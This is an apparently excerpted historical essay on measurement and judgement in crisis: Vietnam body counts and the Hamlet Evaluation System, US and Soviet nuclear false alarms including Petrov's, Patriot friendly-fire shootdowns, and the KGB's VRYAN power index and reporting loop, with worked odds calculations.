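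Askonas also thinks the total was accurate to within 15% or 20%, but for a different reason. He writes that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful than those of infantry patrols. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that troops seldom inspected the places they had bombarded. The Vietnamese figure can't settle whether the total was accurate, since it is rounded to the nearest 100,000, covers a longer period and includes other causes of death.

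Even if the errors canceled out over eight years, they may not have done so in a given month or for a given division, and commanders compared months and divisions. The larger mistake was probably in other parts of the equation. As Askonas argues, the Americans badly underestimated how many casualties North Vietnam would accept and how far it could control its losses. They also had poor figures for enemy strength, which the military and the CIA disputed bitterly in 1967.

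### How the Hamlet Evaluation System graded a hamlet

In October 1966, the month of his gloomy memorandum, McNamara asked the CIA to design a computerized system for measuring progress in the countryside. Its model was a paper system that US Marines had used to track villages since 1965, according to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*. McNamara wanted the new system to track individual hamlets, the small settlements that make up a Vietnamese village. The Hamlet Evaluation System began operating in January 1967.

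Most districts of South Vietnam had an American advisor, usually an Army officer, who worked alongside the Vietnamese district chief. Each month he filled in a worksheet for every hamlet in his district, grading 18 indicators from A (best) to E. The indicators fell into six groups, three about security and three about development. Hamlets wholly under Viet Cong control received the label "VC" instead of grades. The advisor's superiors in the province reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where clerks entered them into a computer.

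*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), the Army's evaluation of the system, preserves the instructions for grading education. If a hamlet's children could reach a government primary school with permanent classrooms, the hamlet got a C when at most 75% of its school-age children were enrolled. A B required at least 90%. A hamlet with 80% enrolled fit neither description, so the advisor had to choose the closer one. Advisors complained about such gaps, and also that the instructions seemed to count only government schools, so a hamlet with a good Catholic school could score badly.

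The other 17 grades in this example are invented. Pool and colleagues converted the letter grades to numbers, from 5 for A to 1 for E, and averaged them.

| Group of indicators | Grades | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy military activity | D, D, C | 7 |
| Enemy political activity | D, D, D | 6 |
| Hamlet defenses | C, C, D | 8 |
| Local government | B, B, C | 11 |
| Health, education and welfare | B, C, B | 11 |
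| Economic development | B, B, C | 11 |

The 18 grades total 54 points, an average of 3.0, so the hamlet gets a C, the grade for hamlets under reasonably secure government control. But the nine security grades average 2.3, close to a D, the grade for hamlets where the Viet Cong had a significant presence at night. The hamlet counts as "secure" because a clinic and some public works raised its average, though they made no one safer.

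The computer then added up the hamlets, of which there were 11,830 in the first report. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014) describes how analysts combined the results into one overall number for the Pentagon's leaders, losing the details particular to each place. In the tables in *The War in Numbers*, 40% of hamlets had an A, B or C in January 1967 and 45% a year later. The share fell back to 40% by May 1968, after the communist offensive, then reached 60% in January 1969 and 81% in January 1970, although fewer than 4% of hamlets ever had an A in these tables.

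The fall in 1968 counts in the system's favor, because a measure that could only rise would have been useless. But some of the rise depended on hamlets that the tables left out. In January 1969 another 1,668 hamlets appeared under "Other", probably because nobody had evaluated them. Counting all of them as insecure would have put the share of secure hamlets at 53%. The South Vietnamese government also might not recognize a settlement as a hamlet if the Viet Cong controlled it completely, which kept it out of the "VC" column.

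According to Belcher, problems with the data led to major revisions in 1969 and 1971. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a catalog of the system's manuals and files, lists programs called "Bayesian Score" and "Bayesian Merge" in the later software. Bayesian scoring in general applies the calculation given earlier for false alarms to each answer in turn. Suppose that half of all hamlets are secure, and that the hamlet chief sleeps elsewhere for safety in 10% of secure hamlets and 60% of insecure ones. If an advisor reports that a chief sleeps elsewhere, the chance that his hamlet is secure falls from 50% to about 14%. This lets an advisor report facts and leave the grading to a formula. But someone must still supply the percentages, and without an independent measure of security those are judgements too.

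### What the Army's evaluation found

Within months of the system's launch, the Army commissioned an evaluation from the Simulmatics Corporation, a private firm, under the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. From August 1967, teams of one Special Forces officer and one civilian visited 40 districts and questioned the advisors, promising them anonymity. In 28 of those districts, Vietnamese interviewers, mostly students from Saigon University, separately questioned 543 residents and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers had briefed the interviewers only on general security in the hamlets. They used the answers to work out how residents and hamlet chiefs would have graded each hamlet, and their analysts added a third set of grades based on both.

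They then calculated how closely the advisors' grades correlated with each set. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Advisors' grades compared with | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | too little information | too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

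Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" from the national level down to districts, and reasonably reliable on security trends. They thought the separate indicators were too unreliable for judging a single hamlet, especially on development, where advisors were much more optimistic than anyone else.

The generous overall verdict relied partly on most of the advisors' ratings falling within one letter grade of the others. The advisors' and residents' ratings were that close in 68.9% of hamlets, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would have produced 66.8%, because most grades were Bs and Cs. The advisors agreed more closely with hamlet chiefs, but that isn't fully independent evidence, since 18 of the 40 advisors named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources, and 30 named the district chief.

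Pool and colleagues had a reasonable reply to part of this. The comparison ratings were also rough, so the advisors probably agreed with the truth more closely than with any of those ratings. Residents could speak to only 16 of the 35 topics on the form, and the advisors may sometimes have known more than the residents. The researchers also said that they were testing whether observers agreed, and that nobody could prove the grades correct without an independent standard, so the study was not a validation in the sense used here. It also left out the E and VC hamlets, which were too dangerous to visit. The security grades deserved moderate trust as a guide to trends, but the development grades deserved very little.

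The Army also asked whether advisors cared more about showing progress than about reporting reality. The researchers found little sign that they did. All 40 advisors said they reported honestly, and only one thought his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. Two said a Vietnamese district chief had unsuccessfully pressed them to change a grade. Provincial officials denied using the grades to judge an advisor's performance. The advisors were also no more optimistic than other observers about security, where an officer might have had the most reason to exaggerate.

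Much of this evidence comes from officers' own accounts of how honestly they reported. In the province averages that Pool and colleagues printed, upward changes far outnumber downward ones. This could mean either real improvement or reluctance to report decline, and the researchers acknowledged that downward changes might be going unreported. *The War in Numbers* goes further, arguing that officers with careers at stake often gave better grades than the facts justified, though it still considers the system more realistic than the body count.

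Timing may explain some of the difference, because in 1967 the grades mattered little to anyone in the field. All but one of the regional commands made almost no use of them in managing the war, and some of their staff distrusted computer reports on principle. Pool and colleagues warned that if senior commanders began to emphasize the system, advisors might take this as a demand for progress. They recommended that the Army judge advisors on candor and accuracy instead.

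### Many metrics and no order among them

Daddis, an Army officer, calls it an inaccurate simplification to say, as the familiar account does, that the Army measured the war by counting corpses because it knew no better. Askonas, who draws on his work, reports that the American command collected more than 180 metrics, on everything from enemy activity to public opinion, and that Westmoreland knew the limits of the body count. But headquarters lacked a strategy definite enough to show which metrics mattered.

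Whether the measurements showed progress depended on how the United States expected to win. Suppose that in one month the body count rose, fewer hamlets were secure and South Vietnamese training improved. That would be a good month if destroying the enemy's main units would open the way to everything else, as Westmoreland believed, but a bad one if control of the villages would decide the war. More data would not settle which view was right. American generals disagreed about how to win. When Kinnard asked them about search-and-destroy operations, the main means of attrition, 38% called the concept sound, 26% said it had been sound only at first, and 32% called it unsound, according to HistoryNet.

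The revisionists are persuasive about headquarters but less so about the war as a whole. Mushen and Schroden still describe the body count as the primary measure of progress from 1966 to 1968. Both accounts can be true, because a command may study 180 metrics while a battalion commander believes that his career depends on one. Askonas argues that no choice of metrics would have solved the problem, since Goodhart's law would apply to any of them. But the Systems Analysis office used ordinary combat reports to test an assumption of the strategy. The reports clearly showed that the enemy largely controlled its own losses, although they could not establish who was winning.

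In October 1967, the Wall Street Journal reported that American strategists wanted a "victory index", a single statistic combining infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. To build one, they would have had to decide how many pacified hamlets were worth one cleared road. Senior intelligence officials had met in secret and failed to agree on a formula, and their superiors told them to keep trying.

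The index is the closest thing to a factual basis for a well-known story about the war, which Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* traces. In the Army strategist Harry Summers's version, officials of the new Nixon administration in 1969 feed a Pentagon computer everything they can quantify about the United States and North Vietnam, and ask when the United States will win. The answer is that it won in 1964. No such program is known to have existed. Summers called the tale a "bitter little story" that people told in the closing days of the war.

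## False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems

Officers watching for a missile attack have minutes to decide whether the missiles on their screens exist, while officials in the Vietnam War could argue for months about what a number meant. American screens showed large Soviet attacks in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet satellite system reported American launches in September 1983. All of these warnings were false, and nobody fired. Crews of the American Patriot air-defense system faced a similar decision during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They acted on the computer's classification and shot down two friendly aircraft.

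### From the satellite to the president

A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the warning system, describes how the Americans planned to use that time. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Radars would then track the missiles, within minutes if they came from submarines near the coast and several minutes later if they came from Soviet territory. According to the National Security Archive, the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. An older radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning for submarine-launched missiles.

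Heat sensors and radars depend on different physics, so the same thing should seldom cause a false alarm in both. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A satellite that detects hot rocket exhaust would not have picked up those echoes, but the United States had no such satellites yet.

By 1979 all the readings went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. Its computers combined them and sent missile counts to the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup command post in Maryland. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and the newer coastal radars, so a duty officer there could compare NORAD's count with data from some of the sensors.

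If a reading looked suspicious, the posts held a telephone conference, which had three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

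Duty officers had a lot of practice at dismissing alarms, partly because the Soviet Union test-launched 50 to 60 missiles a year, but a president would have had no practice and little time. Brzezinski, the national security adviser, believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) gives a figure of perhaps ten minutes.

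### November 1979: a test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing NORAD's computers reached the live display. Screens at all four command posts showed a mass Soviet attack, which looked realistic because programmers had designed it to. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) reproduces a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, but within a minute officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command had noticed contradictions. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected nothing either. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference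 dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

In the meantime NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. In a secret memo written within two weeks of the alarm, Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been "activated" and that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Because the memo was secret, Brown had little reason to mislead the public. But his claim is hard to reconcile with what he told Carter the following June, that the bombers'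 alert status had to rise on any warning of missiles, however unlikely.

NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that after four months of work investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

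Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated any chance of a repeat. Less than four months later, on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data entered the live system twice more by other routes, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). A general was overseeing the test both times, and NORAD immediately recognized the first error.

### June 1980: a line check that looked like a war

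NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts. When a chip failed and put 2s among the zeros, the command posts received what looked like reports of an attack. NORAD's own screen took its data by another route and showed no attack. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers, who had the best information, could not see what had alarmed everyone else.

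A brief false alarm on 28 May put 2,020 missiles on the Strategic Air Command's screen for six seconds, and 9,000 on the backup post's. The serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes they had sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

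In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that officers at the command posts had recognized the data as false within two or three minutes. Apart from the lack of any sensor readings, Hart and Goldwater mention two clues: the numbers did not match any pattern an attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different numbers.

Ending the alarm took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference 14 minutes after the first false reading, according to a NORAD timeline in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*. He later raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that nothing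 was coming. Another command plane, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, had taxied into position for takeoff when the Pentagon's watch officer told it to stop, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Defense Secretary. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, by which time real missiles would have landed.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred on 6 June. A program installed to catch the error missed it. The bomber crews started their engines again, but this time nobody called a threat assessment conference, as Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, noted in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip. In July, Brown reported that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark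 beside the sentence.

NORAD removed missile counts from the line-check message, added error checks, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending to others. An open telephone link connected the command posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's count with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD's separate test center began work that September. GAO later put the cost of fixing the chip and the testing problems at over $16 million. It had been reporting on the computer program's delays and poor performance since 1978, and it blamed the trouble mainly on bad planning and management.

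### Which night Brzezinski's telephone rang

Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, told the best-known story about these alarms in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. Then Odom called a third time to say the other warning systems showed nothing.

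In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) and Wright put it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. and the Strategic Air Command's count of incoming missiles jumped from 200 to 2,020. The November alarm began at 8:50 a.m., according to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

Declassified notes make even the June date uncertain. Odom wrote that he monitored the 3 June conference call and found it "eerie", which leaves open whether he woke Brzezinski. He had certainly received a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, after a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine's missile, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon had considered bringing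 him into that call. Gates retold Brzezinski's story in a 1996 book, and one of them may have combined events from two nights.

Brzezinski's reaction matters more than the date. If the story is broadly true, he believed the warning with only a phone call to go on, while the duty officers, who could see the sensor displays, doubted it.

### How much one alarm is worth

The formula given earlier for a single alarm also works for several sensors, and is easiest to use in the form of odds:

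$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no attack} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000 (the base rate, $b$), the satellites would detect 99% of attacks (the detection rate, $s$), and they give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 (the false-alarm rate, $f$). An alarm is then 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. Multiplying the starting odds by 990 gives about 1 to 100, so the chance that the attack is real is about 1%.

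If a radar with the same error rates also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the satellites', the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, to nearly 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. If the radar is working and shows nothing, the odds fall by a factor of about 100, and the chance of an attack is roughly 1 in 10,000. The officers faced a situation close to this second case in November 1979 and June 1980.

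A second screen fed by the same faulty computer provides no further evidence of an attack, because it would show the same missiles whether or not they existed. Even if two sensors share only a few faults, the second alarm is much weaker evidence. If one in ten of the satellites' false alarms comes from a fault that also sets off the radar, alarms from both mean only about a 9% chance of attack.

The false-alarm rate in this example is close to the early record. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that the system had given seven false alarms since 1960, or about one every 900 days. But NORAD kept no records of computer and communications errors before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year. The base rate of attack is a guess that changes with politics. In a crisis that raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm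 would mean about a 50% chance that missiles were coming. If a working radar showed nothing, the chance would fall to about 1%.

Independent sensors can confirm that a missile is in the air without revealing why it was launched. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four real missiles during a submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A threat assessment conference took five minutes to dismiss the danger.

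### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control center south of Moscow for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds when the sun, a satellite and an American missile field happened to line up.

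Petrov said in interviews years later that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which he thought the Soviet Union had rushed into service, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He said he had not been sure, and had put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

His first two reasons are good, but the third, the empty radar screen, was weak when he made his decision. Soviet radars could not have detected missiles from the American Midwest until well into their flight, so the screen would have been empty for the first few minutes even in a real attack. The small number of missiles was good evidence against a general first strike, but weaker evidence against a strike on Moscow meant to kill the leadership, which might involve only a few.

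Yury Votintsev, then the general in charge of Soviet missile defense, described the alarm after the Cold War and confirmed Petrov's part in it. But historians rely mostly on Petrov's own recollections for what he thought and how sure he was. No log of the night has come to light, and Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep one.

The claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. His job was to report, and he had no authority to launch weapons. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from more than one system. Russia had obvious reasons to say this, but American procedure was similar. Petrov's judgement did remove one serious risk, that frightened leaders would hear of an attack from an officer who believed it was real.

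### The Patriot crews who fired

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft, based on its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. It had sent the aircraft an identification request and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

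The crew followed their training and their rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defense. But the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and the crew's training had included little about false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft changed course.

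On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack better than a war in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

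The shootdowns look like automation bias, which researchers have since studied in detail in experiments, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had little contrary evidence to overlook. Their main independent check was the aircraft's identification signal, and its absence wrongly suggested that the aircraft was hostile. The missile-warning officers, by contrast, had working sensors that contradicted the computer.

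In 1979 and 1980, missile-warning officers became suspicious within one to three minutes, not much longer than the Patriot crew had. The cases differed more in what happened if nobody was sure. Missile-warning officers would consult someone else, and any launch required a deliberate order from the top of the chain of command. The Patriot crew's next step was to fire, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

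A president can usually wait to respond, because submarines would survive a first strike and could retaliate afterward. In the late 1970s, however, American war planners adopted an option to launch land-based missiles before an attack could destroy them. Wright argues that this option adds little to deterrence and should be dropped, because it puts a president in the same position as the Patriot crew, with only minutes to act to prevent a loss.

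### Good safeguards or good luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people caught the machine's mistakes and did nothing irrevocable. Brown told Carter much the same. Much in the record supports this view. No alarm led to a missile attack conference, and starting bombers' engines was a milder step than keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, as the Strategic Air Command had done in the 1950s and 1960s.

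Brown and the senators also worried that officers might fail to respond to a real attack. Brown did not want a string of false alarms to lead officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began during that confusion.

Critics attribute more of the safe outcome to luck. Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if a crisis had made officers more nervous. He also thinks that officials blamed the false alarms on cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. GAO said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It was also lucky that the random 2s produced nonsense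 that differed from post to post, because a fault that showed the same plausible attack on every screen would have been harder to dismiss.

The absence of a disaster is, on its own, weak evidence that the safeguards work. The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 and the seven earlier false alarms make eleven cases. Even if each alarm had a 24% chance of ending in disaster, eleven in a row would pass safely about one time in twenty. The way officers dismissed the alarms is better evidence for the safeguards, because in both 1979 and 1980 they checked independent sensors and found no sign of an attack.

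Low political tension explains less than Wright suggests when he says it encouraged skepticism in November 1979. Officers were still skeptical in June 1980, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Petrov's alarm came in 1983, when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a presidential advisory board later judged that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year. But none of these alarms came during an open confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, so nobody knows how well the safeguards would have worked in one.

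Outsiders could also see American precautions. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond by alerting their own. One official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

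## The KGB's VRYAN program and the 1983 war scare

By 1983, Soviet satellites and radars could give Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States. The KGB wanted days or months of warning, so it built a computer model that compared the overall strength of the Soviet Union with that of the United States, on the theory that Soviet weakness would tempt the Americans to attack. It also told its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack. Both efforts were called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise".

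Popular histories often treat the model and the search for signs as one system. They claim that it helped bring Soviet leaders close to starting a nuclear war during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983. Most historians who have worked in Eastern European archives reject this claim.

The fullest account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a top-secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in 1990 and the US government released in 2015. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. But censors removed most of the review's references to its sources on the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether one person described the model or several did.

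### A score for Soviet power

Soviet officials called the overall balance of military, economic and political power between two sides the "correlation of forces". In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's governing committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB's computer model began running in 1979. Military and economic specialists had given it a database of some 40,000 weighted elements, based on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labor force, natural resources and currency reserves.

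The program fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical; below this, the KGB and the military would warn leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. One passage, with its source blacked out, mentions a Soviet preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the model was part of any military plan or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. The Board was inconsistent about the model's importance. It wrote that reliance on the model was probably a major factor in how Soviet leaders saw the danger of a surprise attack, but two pages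 later it wrote that the model's effect on the Politburo's thinking was unclear.

A low score meant danger only if the KGB was right that decisive superiority might lead the United States to attack. The KGB built this assumption into the model, which could not test it. The best available evidence was against the assumption, because the United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949, had kept a large lead for years afterward, and had not attacked.

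The Second World War was also a doubtful basis for choosing the model's factors. Factory output mattered greatly in a war that lasted six years, but a nuclear exchange could be over in hours. The main deterrent to an American first strike was the number of Soviet warheads that would survive it, and a country with a weak economy could still have many. The Board cited American simulations in which the Soviet Union, after a surprise attack, could deliver about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war aims required. That is roughly 1,500 warheads, enough to devastate the United States. The Board believed the KGB's model would have given a similar result, but it had not seen the model's individual data elements.

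### How weights decide an index

An index of this kind multiplies each ratio of Soviet to American strength by a weight and adds the results. With only three components, military ($m$), economic ($e$) and technological ($t$), the score is

$$I = 100\,(w_m r_m + w_e r_e + w_t r_t)$$

where each $r$ is a ratio, each $w$ is a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 0.9 of American military strength, 0.4 of its economic strength and 0.3 of its technological strength. Analysts who expect a short war might choose weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score is 45 + 12 + 6 = 63, which counts as safe. Analysts who expect a long rivalry might accept the same figures but choose weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Their score is 18 + 16 + 12 = 46, which is close to the critical threshold.

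More accurate data would not resolve this disagreement, because someone still has to decide how much tanks and missiles count compared with factories and laboratories. If the economy and technology share the remaining weight equally, the Soviet Union's score is safe when the military weight is above about 45% and below the critical threshold when it is under about 9%. American officials had failed to agree on such weights for their "victory index" in Vietnam, which had only a few components. VRYAN had some 40,000 elements, so a Politburo member could hardly have told whether a bad score came from a weak economy or from an analyst's opinion about how much the economy mattered.

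Because American power is fixed at 100, the score can also fall while the Soviet Union grows stronger. If the score is 50 and Soviet strength grows by 10% while American strength grows by 20%, the score drops to about 46. A leader who took that drop to mean the Soviet Union had weakened would be wrong.

The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the model seemed to measure a confusing situation scientifically. This is plausible, but the Board gave no example of a leader who trusted it for that reason. Some officials distrusted such systems. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, cites a 1985 memo in which Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party foreign-policy official, noted that American computers had often reported flocks of geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks. He thought the government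 should be just as skeptical of systems built by Soviet scientists.

### What the officers looked for

Yuri Andropov ran the KGB until 1982 and led the Soviet Union from November 1982 until his death in February 1984. In two secret speeches in the spring of 1981, he told KGB officers that they must not miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, published both speeches from the KGB archives in Ukraine.

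In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent detailed instructions to its stations in NATO countries. It estimated that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the attack, and wanted officers to notice the preparations in that time. It warned that the West might disguise them as maneuvers. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never required before.

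*¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, a Spanish study of RYaN (Colom Piella, 2024), describes an August 1984 record from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. According to the record, the services were to use the signs when they could not learn NATO's intentions directly. The Stasi had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, but he was an official who read secret papers and had no part in the decisions.

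The KGB eventually listed 292 indicators in five categories. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, 2014) includes translations of this list and other RYaN papers from the Stasi's files.

| Category | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Political | Unusually full parking lots at the White House; officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls |
| Military | Extra maintenance on nuclear missiles; protective suits for troops |
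| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Eastern Europe; embassies destroying documents in bulk |
| Civil defense | Large blood drives; museums closing to move their collections to safety |
| Economic | Large transfers to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

Officers also had instructions to monitor the movement of gold, jewelry and rare paintings. Jones argues that the full catalog makes RYaN look more rational than the shorter list published earlier did. For example, the KGB had identified two American presidential planes equipped to operate during a nuclear war, whose movements could have been informative.

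Many of the indicators are sensible on their own, but such a long list will produce constant warnings. Suppose each indicator has a 1% chance of appearing for an innocent reason in any two-week period, independently of the others. On average, about three will appear in each period, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 95%. To use the list, the KGB needed to know how often each indicator appeared in ordinary times, how much weight to give it, and which indicators tended to appear together, since a single military exercise could set off several.

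### The reporting loop

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, described RYaN as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Headquarters required officers to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives examples from the London station. In March 1984 the head of the station had an officer report a cruise-missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The station had found the story in a British newspaper but sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", its first such cable in more than three years. That same month a junior officer sent an urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. Another officer reported a local blood-donor campaign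 because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised this report as especially interesting. KGB field reports usually left out specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily see that some of their secret intelligence came from the news.

None of the political officers in London who worked on RYaN believed an attack was imminent. Two told the head of the station that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing to start a war. They suspected that the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

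The odds formula given earlier for missile alarms shows why these reports were such weak evidence. Suppose officers would certainly send an alarming report before an attack, but also send one in 95% of ordinary two-week periods because headquarters insists on it. Each report then raises the odds of an attack by only about 5%. If headquarters forgets about its own pressure and assumes that officers send such reports in only 5% of ordinary periods, it will treat the same report as multiplying the odds by 20. A second report doesn't correct the mistake, because officers wrote it under the same orders.

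Most of this evidence concerns one station, and much of it probably comes from Gordievsky. The dated examples are from spring 1984, several months after Able Archer. They are good evidence that the loop existed in London, but weak evidence of what reached the Politburo in November 1983.

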